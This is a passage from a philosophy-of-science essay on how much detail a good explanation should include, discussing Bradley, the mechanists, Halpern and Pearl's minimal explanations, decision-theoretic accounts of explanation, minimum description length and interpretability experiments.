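But his procedure removes exactly the details that made no difference to the event, regardless of how easy they are to understand. A child who has never heard of momentum would understand more from "the ball was heavy and going fast" than from "its momentum was above 20 kg m/s", although the vaguer sentence doesn't entail that the window broke.

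## The case that more information always explains better

Strevens's procedure and the demand for proportionality both treat leaving out detail as a way to improve an explanation. Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that omission has no value of its own and that adding information always makes an explanation better. In his view, when a vaguer description seems to explain more, as "red" does for the pigeon, vagueness in one particular place has added information.

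### The conductor and the cough

Bradley divides an explanation into a *base*, which states what happened, and a *link*, an if–then sentence that leads from the base to what is being explained. He counts one statement as more informative, or *logically stronger*, than another if it entails the other but isn't entailed by it. "Bob coughed" is stronger than "someone coughed", so naming Bob adds information.

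Adding detail to the if-clause of a conditional has the opposite effect, because the claim then covers fewer cases. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" entails "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", but the second doesn't entail the first.

The conductor comes from an example by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Bob coughed and the conductor was annoyed, but anyone's cough would have annoyed him. Some philosophers would leave Bob out of the explanation, because it made no difference who coughed. Others would keep him in, because he is the one who did. Bradley names Bob in the base and leaves him out of the link:

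- Base: Bob coughed.
- Link: If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed.
- Result: The conductor is annoyed.

Suppose the audience consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. Each of them coughs or doesn't, so there are eight possible patterns of coughing. The conductor's temperament determines whether he gets annoyed or stays calm in response to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible temperaments. That makes 8 × 256 = 2,048 combinations of a pattern and a temperament, and a good explanation rules out all but a few of them.

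| Base | Link | Combinations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bob coughed | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed | 4 × 16 = 64 |
| Someone coughed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Bob coughed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed | 4 × 2 = 8 |

All three explanations entail that the conductor was annoyed. Bradley's, in the last row, leaves the fewest combinations open and entails the other two, but entailment doesn't rank those two against each other. Bradley assumes that a strong base matters more than a strong link, but he allows that there may be a rate of exchange between them, which may depend on context.

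The count includes how the conductor would have responded to coughs that never happened, and the argument needs this. If the links were only about what happened that evening, each of them, combined with "Bob coughed", would be equivalent to "Bob coughed and the conductor was annoyed", and taking Bob out of the link would add nothing. Bradley suggests in a footnote that links in causal explanations should be stronger than the plain "if–then" of logic, which is true whenever its if-clause is false. Leaving Bob out of the link therefore adds information about what would have happened otherwise, which is also what Woodward wants from an explanation.

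### A single standard

On this view, the Goldilocks problem arises because philosophers don't distinguish the two parts of an explanation. There is no tension between wanting detail and wanting generality, because logical strength calls for detail in the base and generality in the link. For the pigeon, the base is that the card was scarlet and the link is that the pigeon pecks at red cards. (Bradley adds a statement connecting them, that scarlet is a kind of red.)

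Bradley has a short argument for valuing logical strength. Truth can't be the only virtue of a belief, or the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, which lacks information, would be as good as a belief could be. Explanations should be informative for the same reason that beliefs should be, so there is no need for a special virtue of omission. Brad Weslake had argued that omission must be a virtue, because this best accounts for why other sciences sometimes explain things better than physics does. Bradley replies that someone who doubts that they do has no need to account for it.

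Vague words in a link don't always add information. "If someone takes a substance with a dormitive virtue, they fall asleep" is true by definition, because a dormitive virtue is a power to cause sleep. Bradley concludes that such a link contains no information about the world. Lewis found some information in the doctor's remark about opium, and on Bradley's division it must be in the base, the claim that opium has this power.

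Bradley's standard also favours long lists of alternatives in the link. Franklin-Hall thought it absurd to explain the pigeon's pecking with such a list, but Bradley accepts the lists because the base still states which alternative occurred. He imagines an alien who wants to know why Sandy, a man, isn't pregnant. The alien reads a biology book with one chapter on why only women get pregnant and another on birth control pills. The first chapter is enough to answer the question, but Bradley thinks leaving out the second wouldn't improve the explanation. The second chapter tells the alien what would have happened if Sandy had been a woman on the pill.

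### Foxes, boiling water and Socrates's left hand

Alan Garfinkel argued in 1981 that too much detail about what happened can ruin an explanation. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit. Saying that there were many foxes about seems a good explanation, but saying that the rabbit came within reach of a particular fox, f, seems a bad one. Garfinkel thought the detailed statement explains only why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit.

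Bradley answers that the detailed statement is worse because it leaves information out. It mentions only one fox, so it doesn't entail that there were many. The same problem arises in explaining why a sealed glass cracked when the water inside was boiled. "The water was boiling" seems better than "molecule A hit the glass with great momentum", but the second statement doesn't entail that the water was boiling, since molecule A might have been an unusually fast molecule in cold water. The fair comparison is with a list of the positions and momenta of all the molecules, which does entail it.

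He also blames Garfinkel's choice of contrast. A detailed explanation can give the positions of the rabbit and 200 foxes, and contrast this with a case where the rabbit was in the same place but there were only nine foxes. This does explain why the rabbit died rather than lived, at least if the nine foxes are well chosen. A fox right beside the rabbit would have eaten it anyway. Choosing a suitable contrast requires knowing which arrangements of foxes are dangerous, and the list of positions doesn't include that information.

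Bradley maintains that the explanation of Socrates' death improves even when we add that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. Suppose you know that a god called Dexter gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. Socrates was right-handed, so his death puzzles you until you learn which hand he used. Bradley infers that any fact can be explanatory given suitable background knowledge, and that a base with more facts is better because it works for more states of background knowledge.

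If Dexter exists, the hand made a difference to whether Socrates died, and everyone agrees that the explanation should include it. If Dexter doesn't exist, information about the hand helps only people who wrongly believe in him. That seems to make the explanation useful to somebody without making it objectively better, a distinction Bradley himself draws. The example therefore gives no reason to include the hand in an explanation in our world.

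### What a finite reader gains

Bradley claims only that more information makes an explanation better when other things are equal, so other features of an explanation may outweigh its informativeness. He also grants that extra detail can make an explanation less useful, so a reader with limited capacity who complains that a complete account is no use to her isn't contradicting him. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers shouldn't give more information than the conversation requires, and Bradley thinks that people who dislike a detailed explanation are reacting to a violation of this rule.

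His advice about links does help such a reader. "If anyone coughs" is no longer than "if Bob coughs", and she can use it at every concert. But strengthening a base nearly always makes it longer. Suppose the concert hall has 2,000 seats and the base records whether the person in each seat coughed. If only Bob did, a reader will go through about 1,000 entries on average before finding him. A base of unlimited strength would also record every fidget and the position of every air molecule.

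The link makes the search easier, because anyone who has it knows to look for coughs. But Bradley wants the link to be as strong as possible too, so it should also cover ringing phones, dropped programmes and wrong notes from the horns. The reader then has to check the base for all of those, and the search problem returns when both parts are as strong as possible. Bradley could avoid this by admitting a second virtue, which favours removing information, and balancing it against logical strength. He mentions this option in another version of *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* but declines to take it.

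Logical strength, like mutual information, doesn't increase when we deduce something from what we already have, so by this measure "the lamp follows switch 7" adds nothing to the table of a million rows. Every mathematical truth is likewise as weak as 1 + 1 = 2, because it rules out no possibility. Suppose a caretaker fails to set out 23 chairs in three equal rows because 23 isn't divisible by 3. The link, "nobody can set out 23 chairs in three equal rows", rules out no more than the one about dormitive virtues, yet it explains the failure very well.

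### From more details to more relevant details

In perhaps Bradley's best example of detail improving an explanation, an Ancient Greek asks why Socrates died. Someone tells her that he drank poison, and then that the poison was hemlock. She asks how hemlock kills. A biologist says that it contains coniine, which disrupts the nervous system, and a chemist adds that coniine blocks the receptors that make muscles contract. Finally, she needs a physicist to explain how coniine interacts with the receptors. Each answer seems to improve on the one before, but she has changed her question from why Socrates died to how hemlock works, which she could ask about anyone who drank it.

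The *new mechanists*, a group of philosophers that includes Craver, concentrate on questions about how things work. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish *etiological* explanations, which cite earlier causes, from *constitutive* ones, which describe a system's parts and how they work together. In their example, a balloon pops while someone heats it with a hair dryer. The heat and the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, explain why it popped. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols. A constitutive explanation of the expansion has to include something about the molecules.

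Bradley counts some mechanists as allies. He quotes Lindley Darden's complaint about mechanism sketches, models whose gaps are sometimes hidden behind "filler terms" that make them look complete. Critics have taken the new mechanists to hold that more detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation. According to Kohár and Krickel's *Compare and Contrast* (2020), these critics object that such a theory can't describe real science, because scientists usually leave out some of what they know about a mechanism.

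Craver denies holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out. This answer alone would put him close to Bradley, who also thinks more detail is better in principle but sometimes inconvenient in practice. Siegel and Craver go further. They require a constitutive explanation to include some details of the mechanism, but deny that this commits them to including every detail or to holding that each added detail makes the model more explanatory.

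Craver and David Kaplan worked out the reply in full in 2020. They define completeness relative to a contrast. An explanation of why a system does P rather than some alternative P′ is complete if it includes *all and only* the factors relevant to that difference. They call this Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon. They argue that, other things equal, a model explains the contrast better if it includes more of the relevant factors.

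Under Craver's test, a part is relevant if changing what it does changes what the whole system does, and setting the system going changes what the part does. Removing the battery from a smoke alarm stops it ringing, and making the alarm ring draws current from the battery. The colour of the casing fails both tests. The contrast in the question narrows the set of relevant parts further. The size of the disc in the horn helps to explain why an alarm rings at a high pitch rather than a low one, but not why the tenant's alarm stayed silent rather than ringing, so a complete explanation of the silence leaves the disc out.

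### How far down to go

Kohár and Krickel think this reply needs changing. They argue that it leads to an odd ontology and multiplies mechanisms, and they find a further problem for completeness on the ontic view. The ontology could seem odd because, if phenomena are contrasts, the alarm's being "silent rather than ringing" and its being "silent rather than beeping" are two phenomena. The alarm would also contain a separate mechanism for every contrast anyone could draw. Completeness could be a problem because nothing can be missing from an explanation on the ontic view, so it is unclear what would count as an incomplete one. These difficulties are much less serious if the alarm has one mechanism and the contrast is part of the question.

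The modified reply still faces two challenges. Mechanists have to say how a contrast determines which factors are relevant, because the test by intervention was designed to find the parts of a mechanism, not the parts that explain one contrast. They also have to say where to stop adding detail. If the horn is relevant, its components and their atoms seem to be relevant too, so the demand for all relevant detail could still lead down to physics. Kohár and Krickel call this the "vertical" version of the objection.

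Their answer, roughly, is to compare the actual mechanism with one that would produce the alternative. They measure the difference between the two as an *edit distance*, an idea from computer science. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, so "cat" is one edit from "coat". Mechanisms with the same constituents have a distance of zero.

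The alarms show how such a comparison could limit how far down an explanation has to go. The alarm in number 12 needs only a battery to work, and this is enough to explain its silence. If it had contained a flat battery, it would have had the same parts as the working alarm in number 14, so the explanation would have to go down a level, to the battery's chemicals, which had run out. It would not have to describe the insides of the horns, because the horns are alike.

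This seems a good answer when there is one obvious mechanism to compare with, but often there are several. A mains lead, for example, would also have made the alarm ring, and it too is a single insertion. The distance also depends on what counts as one part, and Franklin-Hall complained that mechanists have no rule for deciding that.

### When the relevant detail is too much

An explanation that includes all and only the relevant factors may still include far too many for anyone to use. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, agrees with Craver and Kaplan that a model should contain only causally relevant detail. But he argues that modellers of systems as complex as brains can't do without idealisation. Otherwise, as a model becomes more faithful, it may become as complex and as hard to understand as the phenomenon it is supposed to explain,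 a problem known as Bonini's paradox.

Miłkowski counts several practices as idealisation, including simplifying a mechanism's causal structure and lumping factors together in one variable. Lumping needn't involve any falsehood. Suppose a nerve cell has 100 inputs that count equally, and it fires when at least 20 of them are active. The inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. A modeller can replace them with a single variable, the number of active inputs, which has only 101 values. This model always correctly predicts whether the cell fires. It is an abstraction because it only leaves out which inputs were active.

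Suppose that one input counts three times as much as any other. When 18 or 19 inputs are active, including this one, the cell fires although the model predicts that it won't. If each input is active a fifth of the time, independently of the others, the model is wrong roughly 3.5 per cent of the time. Treating the inputs as equal is then an idealisation, and the modeller has to decide whether to accept it.

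Miłkowski's argument doesn't depend on poor measurements or slow computers, so in that sense it applies in principle to any sufficiently complex mechanism. But it assumes that someone has to understand the model. A reader who could take in any amount of detail could use the full list of inputs, and for that reader the argument gives no reason to include anything false.

Bradley would keep the colour of the casing, because he thinks no true detail is worthless. Even if everyone else leaves it out, they can still disagree about details that make a difference but are hard for a reader to handle. For Craver and Kaplan, the strong input is relevant, so including it makes the model a better explanation. They treat the benefits of abstraction, such as ease of use, as virtues of another kind. Phyllis Illari, as van Eck reports in *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation,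 epistemically*, argues instead that a good explanation must describe a mechanism in the world in a way that helps people understand how it works. A model that nobody can follow would then be a poor explanation, however many relevant factors it included.

Part of this disagreement may be verbal. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, argues that philosophers of mechanism often conflate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and explanation. Craver could say that the nerve cell's mechanism is complete regardless of how anyone describes it, and Illari could agree while still asking for a better diagram of it.

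But the modeller still has to choose what to include, and a rule that holds only when other things are equal doesn't settle that choice. Other things are hardly ever equal for a finite reader, because each added detail takes time to read and makes the rest harder to keep in mind. Adding the strong input seems well worthwhile, since it takes one extra term and removes all the errors. If all 100 inputs had slightly different strengths, though, a full correction would take 100 numbers, and the modeller might reasonably accept occasional errors instead. To defend that choice, she would need a way to weigh the errors against the length of the model.

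## Enough information and no more: formal accounts

Someone who leaves details out of a model of a nerve cell needs a standard for deciding whether enough is left. An explanation has *informational sufficiency* for a question if it contains enough information to answer it and no more. If the tenant whose house burned down asks why her smoke alarm stayed silent, "it had no battery" is about right, while "something was wrong with it" is too little and a history of the alarm's manufacturer is too much.

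Grice's maxim of quantity, from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), is that speakers should say as much as the conversation's current purposes require, and no more. He had some doubts about the second part, since an overlong answer might only waste time. But extra information can also raise side issues, and hearers may assume it has a point and look for one, as Potochnik's biologist might on hearing about genes.

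The maxim is no help in working out what a given purpose requires. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* contains a more specific list. Even true explanatory information, he says, can be unsatisfactory in several ways:

- There is too little of it, or it leaves open possibilities that are very unlike one another.
- The explainer had no good reason to believe it and is right only by luck.
- The recipient already knows it.
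- It concerns parts of the causal history that don't interest the recipient.
- There is more of it than the recipient can take in, or it comes in a jumble, or the recipient finds it unconvincing.
- It leaves the recipient with a false belief that the explainer should have corrected.

Lewis adds that these faults aren't special to explanation, since someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network could make the same mistakes. He doesn't say how to weigh the faults against each other, though, and adding detail to fix one may easily cause another. Formal accounts try to settle this by looking for a minimal set of facts, measuring how much an answer improves the listener's decisions, or balancing length against error.

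### Minimal sets

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what a listener knows. In the basic version, she knows the causal model but not all the facts. Let K be the set of situations that she considers possible. A set of facts X then explains an event E, relative to K, if:

1. E happens in every situation in K.
2. In every situation in K where X holds, X is a sufficient cause of E.
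3. No smaller part of X meets condition 2.
4. X holds in some of the situations in K but not in all of them.

Roughly, X is a sufficient cause of E if both actually occur and E depends on X under some setting of the other variables. This requirement is loose enough that if an arsonist's match burns down a forest, his dropping the match and sneezing also counts as a sufficient cause of the fire. Condition 3, the minimality clause, removes the sneeze. Condition 4 excludes anything the listener already knows.

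Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. "The first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation of the fire, and so is "the second arsonist dropped a match", but "they both did" isn't, because it isn't minimal. Suppose instead that the fire needed both matches, and that an investigator thinks lightning may have started it. In one situation she considers possible, only the first arsonist dropped a match, his fire died down, and lightning burned the forest. His match didn't cause the forest fire in that situation, so citing his match alone fails condition 2. The minimal explanation is that both arsonists dropped matches.

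Condition 2 rules out many ordinary answers. Suppose, for example, that Victoria is tanned, and a friend explains that she has been to the Canary Islands. This isn't a full explanation, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have got her tan at a salon. Halpern and Pearl call it a *partial explanation*, and measure its goodness by the probability that the trip is a cause of the tan, given that she went. If the listener is 90 per cent sure that it was sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

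A partial explanation can score very well on this measure and still be useless. If the investigator thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned without oxygen, "there was oxygen" becomes an excellent partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore also consider explanatory power, which depends on how probable the explanation would have made the event before anyone knew it had happened. Oxygen has little explanatory power because its presence does very little to make a forest fire probable.

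### Ten reasons for one result

Computer scientists use a similar idea to explain the output of a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee that output whatever the other inputs are, and which would no longer do so if any input were removed from the set. If an applicant's income and lack of debts together guarantee approval whatever her age and address, but neither does alone, those two facts are a sufficient reason for the approval.

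A committee vote is a simple classifier. A motion needs yes votes from at least three of five members, A to E, and all five vote yes. If A, B and C vote yes, the motion passes whatever D and E do. Two yes votes aren't enough, because the other three members could have voted no. A sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly three votes, so there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 sufficient reasons. Each vote belongs to six of them.

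Minimality alone doesn't single out one of these ten answers, and neither does probability if the members are equally likely to vote yes. If D and E had voted no, there would be a single answer, because the votes of A, B and C would be the only sufficient reason. Larger groups can have far more answers. When all 101 members of a council vote yes, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ sufficient reasons, each consisting of 51 votes.

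Halpern and Pearl's definition gives shorter answers because it doesn't require a cause to guarantee its effect. For someone who knows only the committee's rule and the result, each yes vote is an explanation by itself. Whenever A votes yes and the motion passes, A's vote is a cause, since it would have been decisive if exactly two of the others had voted yes. The same is true of each member's vote, so there are five minimal answers instead of ten. However, a person who hears only that A voted yes may well want to know who else did.

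A sufficient reason can also contain more information than anyone needs, because it has to guarantee the result for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur. If D and E always vote the same way as A, A's vote settles the result in practice, but it still isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

The best answer is probably that everyone voted yes and three votes would have been enough. This describes the count instead of listing votes, so it isn't one of the ten. Halpern and Pearl exclude "either/or" explanations from their definition. Otherwise, a long list of possible causes of a fire would count as an explanation if it left out at least one possibility, which they find artificial. They suggest changing the model instead, for example by replacing the two matches with one variable for whether anyone dropped a match. In the same way, a variable for the number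 of yes votes gives the committee's result a single short explanation. So whether an explanation is minimal depends on which variables the model contains.

### Answers that improve decisions

A lobbyist who wants the committee to reverse its decision needs to know which three members are easiest to persuade. A random one of the ten sufficient reasons is little use to her. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard account for such needs by treating an answer to a why-question as good to the extent that it improves the listener's decisions.

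Their listener, Bob, has to choose an action and is unsure which of several situations he is in. A situation w includes both the facts and how they depend on one another, and R(a, w) is Bob's reward for taking action a in it. The speaker, Alice, knows the actual situation and gives an answer m of the form "because of X". The simplest version of the model works as follows:

1. Bob takes m literally. He rules out every situation in which X was not a cause of the event, and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.
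2. He takes action a with a probability π(a | m) proportional to exp(β × the reward he now expects from a). The *rationality parameter* β is 0 for someone who acts at random. The higher it is, the more reliably he chooses the action that looks best.
3. His expected payoff in the actual situation is U(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) × R(a, w).
4. Alice gives answer m with a probability proportional to exp(β_S × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)]). Here β_S is her own rationality parameter, and the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the answer.

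A *pragmatic* listener goes further and considers why Alice chose this answer. He multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability that she would have given the answer in that situation, and rescales. The goodness of an answer is the difference that it makes to this listener's expected payoff:

Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π_L(a | m) × R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) × R(a, w),

where π_L gives his choices after hearing the answer and π₀ gives his choices without one. If the result is negative, Alice should have said nothing.

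### The thatched roof

A thatched house has burned down during a drought, and Bob asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either causes fires. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch causes fires, only drought causes them, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him in every case, while keeping it is worth 1 if only drought causes fires and −1 otherwise.

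In fact, a fire needs both. Without an answer, Bob expects keeping the roof to pay (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. If he takes answers literally and β is 1, he keeps it with probability exp(−0.5)/(exp(−0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.38. Keeping it really pays −1, so his expected payoff is −0.38. The same calculation gives his payoff after each answer:

| Alice's answer | What Bob expects keeping to pay | Chance that he keeps the roof | His expected payoff |
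|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| "Thatch" | −1.00 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| "Drought" | −0.33 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| "Thatch and drought together" | −1.00 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

"Thatch" and "drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one possibility and raises the probability of the truth from 1/4 to 1/3. But "thatch" rules out the only case in which Bob should keep his roof. "Drought" rules out a case in which he should replace it, so this answer, though true, makes him more inclined to keep it and leaves him worse off than no answer would. The fuller answer helps him no more than "thatch" and takes more effort to give, so Alice should say "thatch".

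Harding and colleagues show that "thatch" is more useful than "drought" without fixing a value for β. But the example requires Bob to be less than perfectly rational. Keeping the roof looks like a losing choice in every row of the table, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace it and get 0 whatever Alice said.

With different prior beliefs, a true answer can leave even a perfectly rational Bob worse off. Suppose he gives "drought alone" a probability of 0.46 and each of the other three possibilities 0.18. Without an answer, he expects keeping the roof to pay 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08, so he replaces it. The answer "drought" raises the probability that drought alone causes fires to 0.46/0.82, or 56 per cent, so he keeps the roof and gets −1.

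A pragmatic listener can be misled even more. In the case with equal probabilities and a β of 1, suppose that Alice has time to name only one cause and names the more useful one. She then says "drought" only if drought alone causes fires. If she says it by mistake when a fire needs both causes, Bob concludes that his thatch is safe. He keeps the roof with probability 0.73, and his expected payoff falls to −0.73.

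The formula for Alice's choice doesn't exclude false answers. Suppose Bob also thought it possible that thatch is so dangerous that keeping it would have a payoff of −5. If Alice falsely convinced him of this, he would keep the roof less than 1 per cent of the time, and his expected payoff would be about −0.01. This is better than he would do with the truth, because after a true answer he would still keep the roof too often. The model already identifies which answers are true, so the obvious repair is to let Alice choose only among those, which makes truth a separate requirement rather than a consequence of usefulness.

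### When a longer or familiar answer is better

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives an example in which a minimal answer is the wrong one. Bob knows that Charlie, Dana or both took his milk. In fact, both did. Halpern and Pearl's minimality clause excludes the answer "Charlie and Dana", because each name alone is an explanation. But Bob wants to confront whoever did it. His utility is 1 if he confronts exactly the right people, −1 if he confronts only an innocent person, and 0 if he confronts both when only one is guilty or only one when both are.

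Suppose that Bob is perfectly rational, takes answers literally and thinks the three possibilities equally likely. After "Charlie took it", confronting Charlie and confronting both look equally good, so he picks one at random and his expected payoff is 0.5. After "they both took it", it is 1. Alice should therefore give the fuller answer unless the effort the extra words require from her and Bob outweighs the gain of 0.5.

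Halpern and Pearl's condition that an explanation must be new to the listener also has exceptions. Suppose Bob arrives late for a meeting and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he suspects that Charlie is also cross about his forgotten birthday. Alice has time to name only one cause and says "because you were late". Bob already knew this, but he can infer that the birthday isn't a cause, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it, so he avoids reminding Charlie of it.

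In the model, cost affects which answer Alice gives but not how good the answer is, because the formula for goodness doesn't subtract cost. For a perfectly rational listener who takes in everything he hears, the complete account is at least as good as any other, because he then knows the actual situation and can choose the best action. To this extent, the model is consistent with Lewis and Bradley's view that length is only a practical disadvantage.

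One could measure informational sufficiency by subtracting the cost from the goodness, but Harding and colleagues leave open how to measure cost. Their speaker and listener always produce and interpret messages correctly, though this may take effort. They mention the chance of misinterpretation as another way to model limited listeners. For the reader with a million-row table of switch settings, the cost accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

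### Length against error

A further approach is to accept some error in return for a shorter explanation. If L(e) is the length of explanation e and D(e) is the error that it leaves, the best explanation is the one with the lowest value of

L(e) + λ × D(e),

where λ says how much extra length a unit of error is worth. Alternatively, one can set a limit on the error and choose the shortest explanation within it.

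The committee gives a simple case. Suppose that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and someone wants to know how the results depend on the votes. Let the length of an explanation be the number of members it mentions:

| Explanation | Members mentioned | Results it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every motion passes | 0 | 50% |
| The committee does what A wants | 1 | 31% |
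| It follows the majority of A, B and C | 3 | 19% |
| It follows the majority of A, B, C, D and E | 5 | 0% |

If mentioning a member counts against an explanation as much as 5 percentage points of error, the best explanation mentions all five. If it counts as much as 10 points, the best is "the committee does what A wants". The explanation that mentions three members is not the best at any exchange rate, because going from one member to three removes about 6 points of error per extra member, while going from three to five removes about 9. Anyone who finds the step to three worthwhile will therefore go on to five. But if the reader will accept an error of up to 20 per cent, the shortest explanation within that limit mentions three. So using an exchange rate and using a limit can lead to different choices from the same list.

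Statisticians can use the *minimum description length* principle to decide when a reduction in error justifies a longer description. They measure both length and error in bits, counting error as the length of the corrections a reader would need to recover the data exactly.

This gives the modeller of the nerve cell a way to decide what to include. A model that ignores the one strong input among the cell's 100 is wrong in about 35 cases out of 1,000. Identifying one case among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so correcting all the errors takes about 350. Identifying the strong input takes only 7 bits, plus a few more to specify its strength, so the modeller should include it.

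Now suppose all 100 inputs have slightly different strengths, and treating them as equal gives the wrong result in 1 per cent of cases. At 7 bits each, the strengths take 700 bits. Over 1,000 cases, the corrections take about 100 bits, so the modeller should leave the strengths out. Over 10,000 cases, the corrections take about 1,300 bits, so she should include the strengths. The right amount of detail depends on how many cases the explanation has to cover.

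This method treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. A missed warning of a fire, for example, is worse than a false alarm. The decision model can weight errors by the payoff that the listener loses. When Alice looks for the answer with the highest U − Cost, she is in effect minimising the answer's Cost plus the payoff that Bob loses by not having a better answer.

Length is also harder to define than the committee example suggests. In English, "it follows the majority" is shorter than "it follows the majority of A, B and C", although the shorter phrase involves more members. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can exceed the entire length of a short explanation.

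A short explanation isn't always easy to understand. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives the example of a short circuit that caused a fire and was the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" is usually a better explanation than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". But the longer explanation is better for someone who knows which event the longer phrase refers to and has never heard the term "short circuit".

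Dennett's chess-playing Game of Life is a more extreme case, because its rule and starting grid describe it compactly but take an enormous amount of computation to use. A suitable measure of length has to count the reader's work as well as the symbols on the page. Usable information is defined with a limit on what the reader can compute, and compact proofs about neural networks are measured by the computation needed to check them.

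### Variables and understanding

The model assumes that the listener already has the right variables. Bob doesn't know how thatch, drought and fire depend on one another, but he knows to consider them. If he had never thought of electrical faults, none of the situations on his list would include one, and ruling out situations couldn't add one that did. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* concedes that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable that the listener didn't have. As a first attempt at a solution, it suggests representing the listener's knowledge hierarchically.

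This account leaves out what Dennett's Martians would gain from hearing "he bought 500 shares." The answer would give them exactly the description they lacked, but its goodness would be zero because it would not change their predictions or choices.

Another worry is that usefulness isn't the same as understanding. If Alice said "replace your roof" instead of "thatch", Bob might do at least as well, but he wouldn't learn why the house burned down. Harding and colleagues reply that an answer to a why-question has to give causal information, which the listener then uses to decide for himself what to do. Causal information is also useful for more than one purpose. Suppose Bob might secretly want his house to burn down for the insurance money. "Thatch" helps him whichever outcome he wants, but "replace your roof" would be bad advice if he wanted a fire.

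A speaker often has no idea what the listener has to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a *manipulation game*, in which the listener chooses one variable to change to start or prevent the event. His score is the probability that changing it would work. Suppose that 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60 per cent of the time, independently of the roofs. If a fire needs both, changing the thatch makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it scores 0.6, while changing the drought scores only 0.1. Alice should say "thatch". If either is enough, the thatch scores 0.4 and the drought 0.9, so she should say "drought". This fits several psychology experiments, which found that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an event needs both causes, and the usual one when either would have been enough.

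But a listener who knew only which variable to change could play this game perfectly with no idea how thatch catches fire. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* mentions that one could extend the game to test whether the listener can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. That would bring the game closer to Woodward's view of what explanations are for.

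Scientists often ask why something happens without facing a practical decision, and Harding and colleagues accept that applying their model to such questions needs more philosophical work. They also point out that a decision in their sense can be very abstract. In their version of the pigeon example, Bob gets a reward only if he buys targets in exactly the colours the pigeon will peck at, so he has to know precisely how its pecking depends on colour. One could model a curious scientist in the same way, as someone rewarded for identifying the correct causal structure.

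But in that case, any detail about the structure might help, so the only reason to stop adding detail would be the effort it takes. Someone who sees how Newton's laws entail Kepler's would also get the same reward as someone who has only learned from a reliable source that they do.

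## What people do with full detail: experiments, a chip and a worm

Harding and colleagues leave open how to measure the effort an explanation requires of its listener. Experimenters can measure part of it by timing people as they use explanations of different lengths and checking their answers. Other researchers have studied systems whose parts are nearly all known and tried to work out from those parts how the whole system works.

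### Which additions slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested explanations written as a *decision set*, a list of if–then rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand but presented them as the output of a machine learning system that had studied aliens in order to recommend meals or medicines for them. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if an alien is grumpy and it is raining. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether the verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

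The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the results of 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The ranges below cover the meal and medicine versions:

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
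| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added about 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, length in only one, and repetition in neither. A single new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, so word and line counts are poor measures of how much time an explanation takes readers.

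A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. The rules either spelled it out each time or defined a name for it and then used the name. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the combination out. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The design may also have put names at a disadvantage, because each name appeared only twice after its definition and the next question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to benefit from learning the name.

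Woodward thinks an explanation should answer questions about what would have been different. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions like these than to predict a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong.

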